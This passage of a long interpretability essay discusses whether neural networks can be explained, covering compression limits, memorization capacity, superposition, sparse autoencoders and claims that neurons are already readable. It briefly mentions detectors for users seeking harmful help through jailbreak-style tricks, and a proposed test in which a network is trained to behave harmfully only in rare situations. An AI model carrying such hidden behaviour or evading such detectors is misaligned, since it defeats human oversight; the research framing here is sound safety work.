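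Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove this expectation. By "unexplainability" he means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a network uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with their weights, is a copy of the network. One that mentions only the two most important is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Yampolskiy then treats explanation as lossless compression, which shortens a file but allows a computer to restore it exactly, and points out that no method can shorten every file.

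The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes much the same dilemma in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she objects to explaining a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and even one that nearly always agrees may do so for different reasons. For example, if a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, someone who studies only an imitation of it may think the model relies on race, because race correlates with both.

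But Rudin wants people to use simple models instead of ones they can't understand, and her evidence shows that good performance doesn't always require complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information and is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision. The claim that a capable network has no short description is therefore plausible for tasks like seeing and talking, but false for some other tasks on which people have used complicated models.

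### What counting can prove

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching to another programming language changes this by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. A string that repeats 01 a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The shortest program that prints a record of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record.

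The reason is that there are too few short programs to go round. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by ten bits or more has at most n − 10 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs are at least ten bits shorter than a string of n bits, and each program prints at most one string. These programs can therefore print fewer than 1 in 512 of the 2ⁿ strings of that length. Fewer than 1 in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by at least a hundred bits.

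Yampolskiy relies on this theorem, which is true but concerns the set of all strings. Nearly every string of a million letters is gibberish that no program can shorten, yet ordinary software can shorten any novel by more than half. Training does not choose weights at random, so we can't infer from the share of incompressible files among all possible files whether a given network is incompressible. Yampolskiy would need a reason to think that the decisions of a capable system resemble random strings. He does argue that a system limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one, but this assumes that some of the best decisions have no explanation, which is what he set out to prove.

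The weights also contain information that has no effect on what the network does. If we reorder the 512 neurons of the modular addition network and move their connections with them, the network computes the same function. There are about 2³⁸⁷⁵ such orders, so roughly 3,875 bits of the file record only which order training produced. So a file of weights could be incompressible even if the function it implements is simple.

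In general, nobody can prove that a particular network has no short description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that for any consistent set of axioms there is a number L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove, of any specific string, that its complexity (the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it) is above L. If somebody could, we could write a program that checks all possible proofs in order until it finds one that shows some string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program has to contain only the axioms, a proof checker and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. It would then print a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. With the usual axioms of mathematics, the program would probably fit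 into a few kilobytes, so nobody will be able to prove from those axioms that a terabyte of weights has a complexity of even a megabyte.

This limits what people can prove, but they may still have excellent reasons to believe that a network is complex. If someone trains a network on a million coin tosses until it can recite them, the counting argument makes it nearly certain that the network has no description much shorter than a million bits.

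Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which makes it a poor measure of what people can understand. A very short program could play Go perfectly by examining every possible continuation and choosing a move after which the opponent can't avoid losing, but no computer will ever finish the calculation. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the training code and random seed also give a short description of the weights of a Go network that learned entirely by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. Anyone who ran this code with the same seed would recover every weight but understand the network's play no better than before.

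So a Go network lacks a description that is both short and usable by people, but no theorem about compression shows that such a description is impossible. Lillicrap and Kording recognise the difference between a short description and a usable one. They say that people best understand networks through the code that trains them, and they advise neuroscientists to study learning instead of its results. They also write that it may one day be possible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and that anyone who disagrees could try to prove it impossible.

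### Does understanding require a summary of the whole?

An encyclopaedia contains thousands of facts that don't follow from one another, so no paragraph could replace it. People can still understand it, because they know how its alphabetical order and cross-references work and can read one article without reading the others. A network could be understood in the same way if it kept its facts in something like a table and had a describable procedure for looking them up. But people would also need to be able to read its parts separately, which they couldn't do if every weight helped to store every fact.

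People can also explain one behaviour of a network without explaining the rest. When CLIP classified an apple by the paper label stuck to it, researchers traced the mistake to neurons that also respond to written names. They did not need the general rules of image recognition that Hinton thought didn't exist. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights at zero. Their circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text about as well. When the researchers disabled the few units in these circuits, the models did much worse at the tasks. The result covers only simple behaviours in specially trained models, but it shows that the length of an explanation depends on what it explains, and that developers can partly influence it.

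In their dilemma, Yampolskiy and Rudin treat an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. "A higher income never turns an approval into a refusal" leaves out most of the loan classifier but is exactly true. In the mortgage example, suppose that two factors put the applicant ten points below the threshold and the other 98 could have added at most three points in total, whatever their values. Then "these two factors were enough for a refusal" is short, accurate and useful, although nobody could rebuild the network from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar mistake when they infer that there is no brief explanation because there is no tiny working model. Some decisions will depend on a hundred small contributions, however, and the dilemma does apply to those.

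An explanation can help even if its details are false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to Rudin and others with the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate, but students still learn something about gases from the simpler law. Fleisher argues that a simple imitation of a network can be the same kind of idealisation. People can follow it, and it shows which inputs made little difference and highlights one causal pattern among many.

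Lillicrap and Kording had already rejected the analogy with gases. Atoms in a gas are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past, so a few averages can describe the whole gas. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of events since birth, and one could say much the same of the units in a trained network. This is a good reason not to expect a single gas law for networks. But Fleisher gives another example, which doesn't depend on identical parts. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this could evolve, biologists use a model in which bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and form an infinite population.

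Other simplifications do more harm. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a pollution model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing, the model cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres but tracked nitrogen from farms much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and RIVM later removed the simplification. Physicists know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, but people who rely on a simple imitation of a network usually have no such knowledge. Fleisher has shown that an inaccurate explanation can provide understanding, but whoever uses one still has to find out where it fails.

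The length of a description also depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, agree that comprehension and compression are closely linked, but distinguish three things people call simplicity: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length given what the reader already knows, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These can rank explanations differently. For example, "It adds the angles on five dials" is a very short account of the modular addition network, but it means little to a reader who doesn't know trigonometry.

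### Rare cases

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary drops those cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones. After reviewing a series of disappointing methods, Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend trying to understand models, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following molecules.

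They are right that a summary with exceptions can't support a guarantee. But a short statement can cover every input if it describes a limit on the network's behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, as the one about income does. A rare failure can also have a simple cause. One mechanism explained CLIP's trouble with labels. Nobody knows whether the most dangerous rare behaviours of language models also have simple causes, or whether each has its own complicated causes. If the causes are complicated, short explanations will not reveal these behaviours, and engineers will have to rely on other safeguards.

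### How much of a network is memory?

If Lillicrap and Kording are right, the incompressible part of a network should consist largely of particular facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this part in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random sequences of 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no rule can predict, so a network can do better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The premise that there is no short description is almost certainly true for these networks, because they hold millions of random bits.

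Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text behave differently. They memorise individual passages until they run out of room, then begin to learn reusable patterns while the amount they have memorised falls. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. By the researchers' figures, one such model was trained on around 7 terabytes of text, about two thousand times as much, so what it learned can't be a copy of its training data. The researchers also doubled the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits, but capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the bits in a file of weights therefore don't store data, and the file's size overstates how much there is to describe.

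The exact capacity depends on how one measures it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight for networks that had to memorise random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think earlier studies trained their networks too briefly and tuned them too little. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without a mistake, for sets of 45 to 49,920 facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

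That doesn't get round the counting argument, because those weights exclude the embedding table, which gives each name its own list of numbers and which grew along with the number of facts. As the facts multiply, most of the information has to be in the table. Basareh and colleagues also tried sets of facts with some structure. In one set, a relation that held between two things also held in reverse, and in another, pairs of facts implied a third. The transformers used both regularities to store the facts in less space, so the length of a description depends partly on how orderly the facts are.

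Other evidence suggests that a network's store of facts depends more on its size than its skills do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Many asked for facts such as an institution's founding year, which takes about nine bits to store if it could be any of 500 years. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the logarithm of the number of weights accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Newer models did not know noticeably more of these facts for their size than older ones. On standard tests of general ability, by contrast, Li cites an estimate that the number of weights needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. This suggests that the skills in today's large models may need far fewer weights than the models have. However, the contrast may be weaker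 in ordinary use, because Li chose questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, and developers tune their models for the standard tests.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the two parts inside a model with 7 billion weights. They measured how sharply the model's average error over many texts rises when the weights change in a given direction. The average rises sharply for directions that many texts depend on and only slightly for those that matter to just a few. They then removed the directions with the least effect from three layers. The edited model could complete only 3.4 per cent of the training passages that it had previously recited word for word, down from 99.9 per cent before the edit.

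Editing the model affected its other abilities to very different degrees. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a text containing the answer. When it had to recall facts without such a text, it kept only 74 to 86 per cent, and it lost rarely mentioned facts, such as who runs which company, much more readily than common ones. Arithmetic scores fell to between 66 and 74 per cent of the original. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

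This is fairly good evidence for the encyclopaedia picture, in which a network has general procedures and a partly separable store of particulars. But the separation isn't clean, because the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text and harmed arithmetic, which follows simple rules, nearly as much as memory. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculates them with narrow, specialised machinery. Either way, a network's implementation of a task can be complicated even when the task is simple to describe.

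### How far do networks shrink?

Engineers shrink networks for practical reasons. They can prune a network (set some of its weights to zero), quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits), or distil it (train a smaller network to imitate it). In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that simple pruning of the Pythia family of language models steeply raised their error on mathematics and code once fewer than 80 per cent of the weights remained. Quantization did little harm down to 4 bits per weight but a great deal at 3. Across a wider group of twelve models, the same treatment did a hundred times more damage in some cases than in others.

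von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared the methods on more than 40 sets of tests. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, they report these shares of the original scores:

| Treatment | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the weights pruned (Wanda) | 84% | 40% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits (AWQ) | 100% | 87% |
| Half the size, then distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 92% | 47% |
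| Half the size, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95% | 61% |

This seems to contradict Li and Merullo, since here knowledge survives and reasoning doesn't. The conflict is probably partly due to differences between the tests. Von Rad and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on common subjects, not with obscure founding years. Two of their three reasoning tests use maths problems, where small errors add up, and Merullo and colleagues also found arithmetic to be fragile. If pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right falls from about 90 to 35 per cent. Still, the results are evidence against the simple view that reasoning is a small, robust core surrounded by facts that can be removed without damaging it.

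These methods shrink a network by a factor of two, four or perhaps ten, but reducing a terabyte to a paragraph would require a factor of about a billion. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that even networks for ImageNet, a standard test in which computers sort photographs into categories, needed around 100,000 weights after compression, and that the compressed versions were no easier for people to read. Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that no paragraph will do everything a large language model does. The limits of compression are weaker evidence about whether a network can be explained, because a pruned or distilled network still has to perform the whole task and can't draw on what a human reader already knows.

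### Measuring length against accuracy

The contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go suggests an experiment. Researchers could write explanations of one network at several lengths, say a paragraph, ten pages and a thick book. They would give these to people who have no access to the network, and test how well the readers predict its answers to new questions and the effects of internal changes. The readers would also get a searchable table of facts, so that details such as founding years don't add to the length of the explanations. If a capable network has no usable summary, the predictions should improve only slowly as the explanations get longer, and more slowly still for more capable networks. If ten pages do nearly as well as the book, that network does have a usable summary.

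A measure of complexity that doesn't simply count weights would make it easier to choose comparable networks for such an experiment. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested one on the Pythia models, the local learning coefficient, which comes from a mathematical theory of learning. Estimates of the coefficient closely tracked how far the researchers could compress a model, and the relationship was sometimes linear.

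To test the objection about rare cases, one team could train a network to behave harmfully only in unusual circumstances, and another team could try to find those behaviours from the explanations alone. A stricter test would use compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a promising way to judge explanations. A compact proof shows that a network performs at least as well as some stated level, and it is shorter than a check of every input because it uses facts about how the network works. An explanation that leaves out an important exception will either fail to yield a proof or yield one with a weaker guarantee.

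## Does superposition make networks unreadable?

If training makes unrelated concepts overlap within a network, no small part of the network has a meaning of its own, and people have to separate all the concepts before they can understand any part. Many interpretability researchers came to believe that networks were like this, based on a few odd neurons and a theory that explained them.

### A neuron for cats and cars

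In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. Much of it was easier to read than they had expected. They could trace how the network built a circle detector from curves, and a dog-head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But one neuron, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. High activation in a polysemantic neuron like this could mean either, so we can't tell from the neuron alone what it contributes to the circuits it feeds. They also found a car detector whose signal spread into several neurons that otherwise seemed to detect dogs.

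Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). There are far more features worth detecting than a network has neurons, but most are absent from any one input. Few sentences mention Zurich, for example. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly, though it would occasionally mistake one feature for another. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks kept more of them than they had dimensions, often with the directions arranged in regular shapes.

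### How five features fit into two dimensions

One of those shapes is the pentagon. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but five directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions by cos 144°, or about −0.81.

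If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Suppose the network then subtracts a threshold of 0.31 and replaces anything negative with zero, as the neurons of the loan classifier do. The readings become 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the network finds only feature 1, though at a reduced strength.

The scheme can fail when two features are present together. When features 1 and 3 are present, the five readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so only feature 2, which is absent, passes the threshold. The network would be useless if each feature appeared independently in half of all inputs, because two or more would be present 81 per cent of the time. If each appeared in one input in a hundred, two would coincide in only about one input in a thousand, and half of those pairs would be neighbours, which don't cause this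 problem.

Larger spaces can hold many more directions with little overlap. The overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. If we chose 10,000 directions at random, they would form about 50 million pairs, and the chance that any pair overlapped by more than 0.2 would be about 1 per cent.

Small overlaps still add up. If k features are present in this space at strength 1, the typical interference in the reading of any other feature is √(k/1,000). With ten features present, that is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is five times that, so a false reading among the 10,000 features occurs in about one input in 350. With 200 features present, the typical interference is 0.45, and about 1,300 absent features pass the threshold. So superposition works only if few features are present at a time.

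### Can anyone unmix the features?

The pessimistic view is that superposition makes a network unreadable. As Cammarata describes it, the network could have distributed its features across neurons in many almost equally good ways, so the features that share a neuron tell us almost nothing about what the neuron is for. Studying neurons more closely would not help, because any neuron's set of responses would be an accident of training.

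However, a mixture can be arbitrary and still be recoverable. In 2006, David Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao published the central results of compressed sensing. Suppose a list has n entries, only k of them nonzero, and we see only some random weighted sums of the entries. Roughly 2k ln(n/k) sums are enough to recover the whole list. We do this by choosing, from all the lists that would produce those sums, the one whose absolute values have the smallest total. For 10,000 features with ten present at a time, this takes about 140 sums, and a space of 1,000 dimensions provides 1,000. Hospitals use the same mathematics to shorten MRI scans.

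This method requires us to know the features' directions, and nobody has a list of them for a trained network, but they can be inferred too. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that, under mild conditions, enough sparse mixtures determine the directions that went into them, except for their order and scale. The number of samples in the proof can be astronomically large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical method. A network also has to use its own features, and if a later layer responds to a feature after a weighted sum and a threshold, someone with the weights can calculate the same sum. It is hard to know which of the endless possible sums to calculate.

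Superposition therefore doesn't show that networks are impossible to understand in principle. But if the activations of real networks turned out not to be sparse mixtures of fixed directions, or if no practical method could find those directions, superposition could support an empirical argument that networks can't be understood.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main method that researchers have tried is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x of one layer, say 4,000 numbers, and turns them into a much longer list f, almost all of whose entries should be zero:

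f = max(0, Ex + b)

It then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

x̂ = Df + c

E, D, b and c are weights that training sets so as to make the following quantity small on many texts:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor copies, and the second penalizes many or large entries. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the largest entries, perhaps 32, and set the rest to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the original space and a candidate feature. To find out what a candidate feature stands for, researchers collect the passages in which its entry in f is largest, and usually ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.

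In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method on their model Claude 3 Sonnet, with lists of up to 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers fixed that entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to say that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the entry's direction was related to the bridge, and the autoencoder had found it without being told to look for bridges. But the autoencoders left up to about 35 per cent of the variance in the real activations unexplained.

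### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The part of the activations that an autoencoder misses matters to how well the model works. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a model with one layer's activations replaced by an autoencoder's copy usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had often reported this damage as a small rise in error, which obscures its size because good models differ only slightly in error. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, replied that the comparison seemed right but that the correct curve for converting error into computing power is hard to find. Tracing a circuit through many layers requires inserting many autoencoders, which may increase the damage.

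Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the candidate features are the network's own units. They moved entries from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some entries made the smaller autoencoder's copy of the network's activity more accurate, so it had missed something. Others were only variants of entries it already had. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the directions the first had found, and these split into further directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into directions for things like "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They found no dictionary size at which the method produced indivisible features. This matters less if, as Williams and colleagues argue, there is no single correct way to divide a network, but a researcher's choice of dictionary size still partly determines which features the network appears to have.

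Readable features can also come from networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies of them with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were words that activated the feature. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance.

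Random networks can do well on this test because text is already sparse. A word like "serendipitous" rarely appears, and a random network preserves enough of the input for an autoencoder to recover the word. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted the distinct words that activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few. The experiment discredits a popular score but leaves open whether autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models.

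In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of ways to detect users seeking harmful help from a model, including through tricks absent from the detector's training data. A simple classifier that used the model's raw activations was nearly perfect. A classifier that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even its training examples. With about twenty features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the raw-activation classifier on the unfamiliar tricks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a simple classifier needs examples of the concept it detects. Still, the autoencoder had evidently lost some of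 the model's information about harmful requests.

The problem may be the assumption that a feature is a direction and that moving further in that direction means more of the feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it one adds to the activations. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer the model towards a different task but, when added together, steer it towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt used an optimiser to find these directions, so they may never occur when the model reads ordinary text. Hewitt sees no good reason to call the directions from sparse autoencoders more natural, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural". Hewitt accepts that models may use some directions as the assumption describes, which would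 be enough for partial explanations but not for a guarantee that a steered model will behave as intended.

### Were the odd neurons misread?

All this work assumed that the neurons needed untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata withdrew the evidence from *Zoom In*.

The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined 4e:55, the neuron for cats and cars. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by altering an image step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that the altered images tended to acquire whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. The team adjusted the procedure so that the images activated the neuron as real photographs do, and they also looked for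 whatever suppressed it most. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all activated the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The team concluded that it detects V shapes.

"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers the flames and the fireboat. If this description is right, experts had for years mistaken their lack of a suitable word for disorder in the network.

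The cars among the dogs have a similar explanation. According to 高, automated agents traced the signals through the circuit, disabled parts of it, and found that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, such as a car seen from the front. The original reading requires later neurons to recover the car from the combination, and Cammarata says that none do. *Zoom In* presented no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

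Two examples can't show how the rest of the network works, so Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has 480 neurons, and the whole signal must pass through it. The team cut the layer to ten neurons and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they are short of neurons, these ten should have been unreadable. Cammarata reports that all ten were readable but that each detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles.

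The last layer of the original InceptionV1 looks like a jumble, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. When the network was given changes that developers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with the same size and training data. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and could interpret them all. In smaller versions a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones different neurons specialised in particular cars. The 99 per cent figure in the essay refers to the last layer of a redesigned image classifier, though headlines applied it to AI in general.

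### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's figures for language models are lower and less certain. They come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

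By comparison, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The three studies used different models and standards, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is due to better tools. Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look better. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and each of those would still have two jobs.

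Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as a separate job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether these are separate jobs. The audit sometimes listed further "unrelated" jobs for this neuron, but in most of them the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it only looked at the words before.

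Cammarata calls most of the remaining oddities recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one feature, then to related features, then to features related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last features have nothing obvious in common.

This would make networks much easier to understand than superposition would. If a neuron's jobs grew from one another, a researcher who sees "diy" has some idea where to look next, whereas knowing three jobs from an arbitrary assortment doesn't help anyone guess the fourth. But a resourceful person can find a chain of sensible steps between almost any two things. 高 gives an example of a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in fields, and ends at broccoli. Cammarata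 has watched some neurons grow during training, which is better evidence than a chain made up afterwards, but the essay would be more convincing if people had predicted the new jobs before they appeared.

### How the essay fared

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton's objection, that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, concerns whole models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question.

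Potts had a point in October, when the evidence was an essay and an informal audit. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons. For every word, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero, and the error rose by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what individual neurons do. From these, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones the language model had guessed from its description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

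The first of these results is easier to achieve than it sounds. If a neuron responds to one kind of chemical reaction, even the broad description "chemistry" will separate the passages that activate it from random text almost perfectly. Guessing the activations is a harder test, but it covers only the neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations have most of the effect, and they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

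Within three weeks, inneratom-ai pointed out that the 7.8 per cent figure leaves out a group of neurons that is always switched on. With that group included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. It then measured how many neurons 23 models need per word to keep the error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per word rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rises about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in Granite.

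These figures don't contradict Cammarata's main claim. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each word, and every one of them could still have a clear function. An account of what they do together would then be very long, but that is the problem of complexity again rather than one of tangled concepts. inneratom-ai raises a more direct doubt about mixtures of experts. These models sort words before they reach the neurons, which may make a neuron look more selective than it is. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method did the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

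Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also describes it by what it adds to the model's output. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. These inputs seem as unrelated as those of the neuron for cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron can still add different concepts in different contexts, but its contribution to a particular answer is usually readable.

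They also switched neurons off until the model got a fact wrong. They usually had to switch off many, and these generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model without superposition could store more facts than it has neurons. If each fact depended on a different combination of three concepts, a thousand concepts would be enough for 166 million facts.

The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work on neurons but recalls that people originally wanted interpretability to explain, and even anticipate, problematic behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A neuron's description comes from the texts on which researchers observed it. The neuron for "John" would have looked like a Bible neuron to a researcher who had only religious texts. No one knows what most neurons do on inputs unlike those researchers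 have tried.

### Superposition between the neurons

Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, there could still be superposition in the residual stream, a list of numbers for each word that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers, but about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) write to it, so they can't each have their own dimension.

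In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. ("MLP" refers to the transformer layers that contain neurons, as opposed to attention.) The claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. The stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. For example, Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size overlap by about 0.016. If 10,000 neurons each wrote to the stream with strength 1 in random directions, the interference at a later neuron would typically be about 1.6, enough to hide a real signal of strength 1. Linsefors also doubts that correcting such errors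 would be worthwhile for a model.

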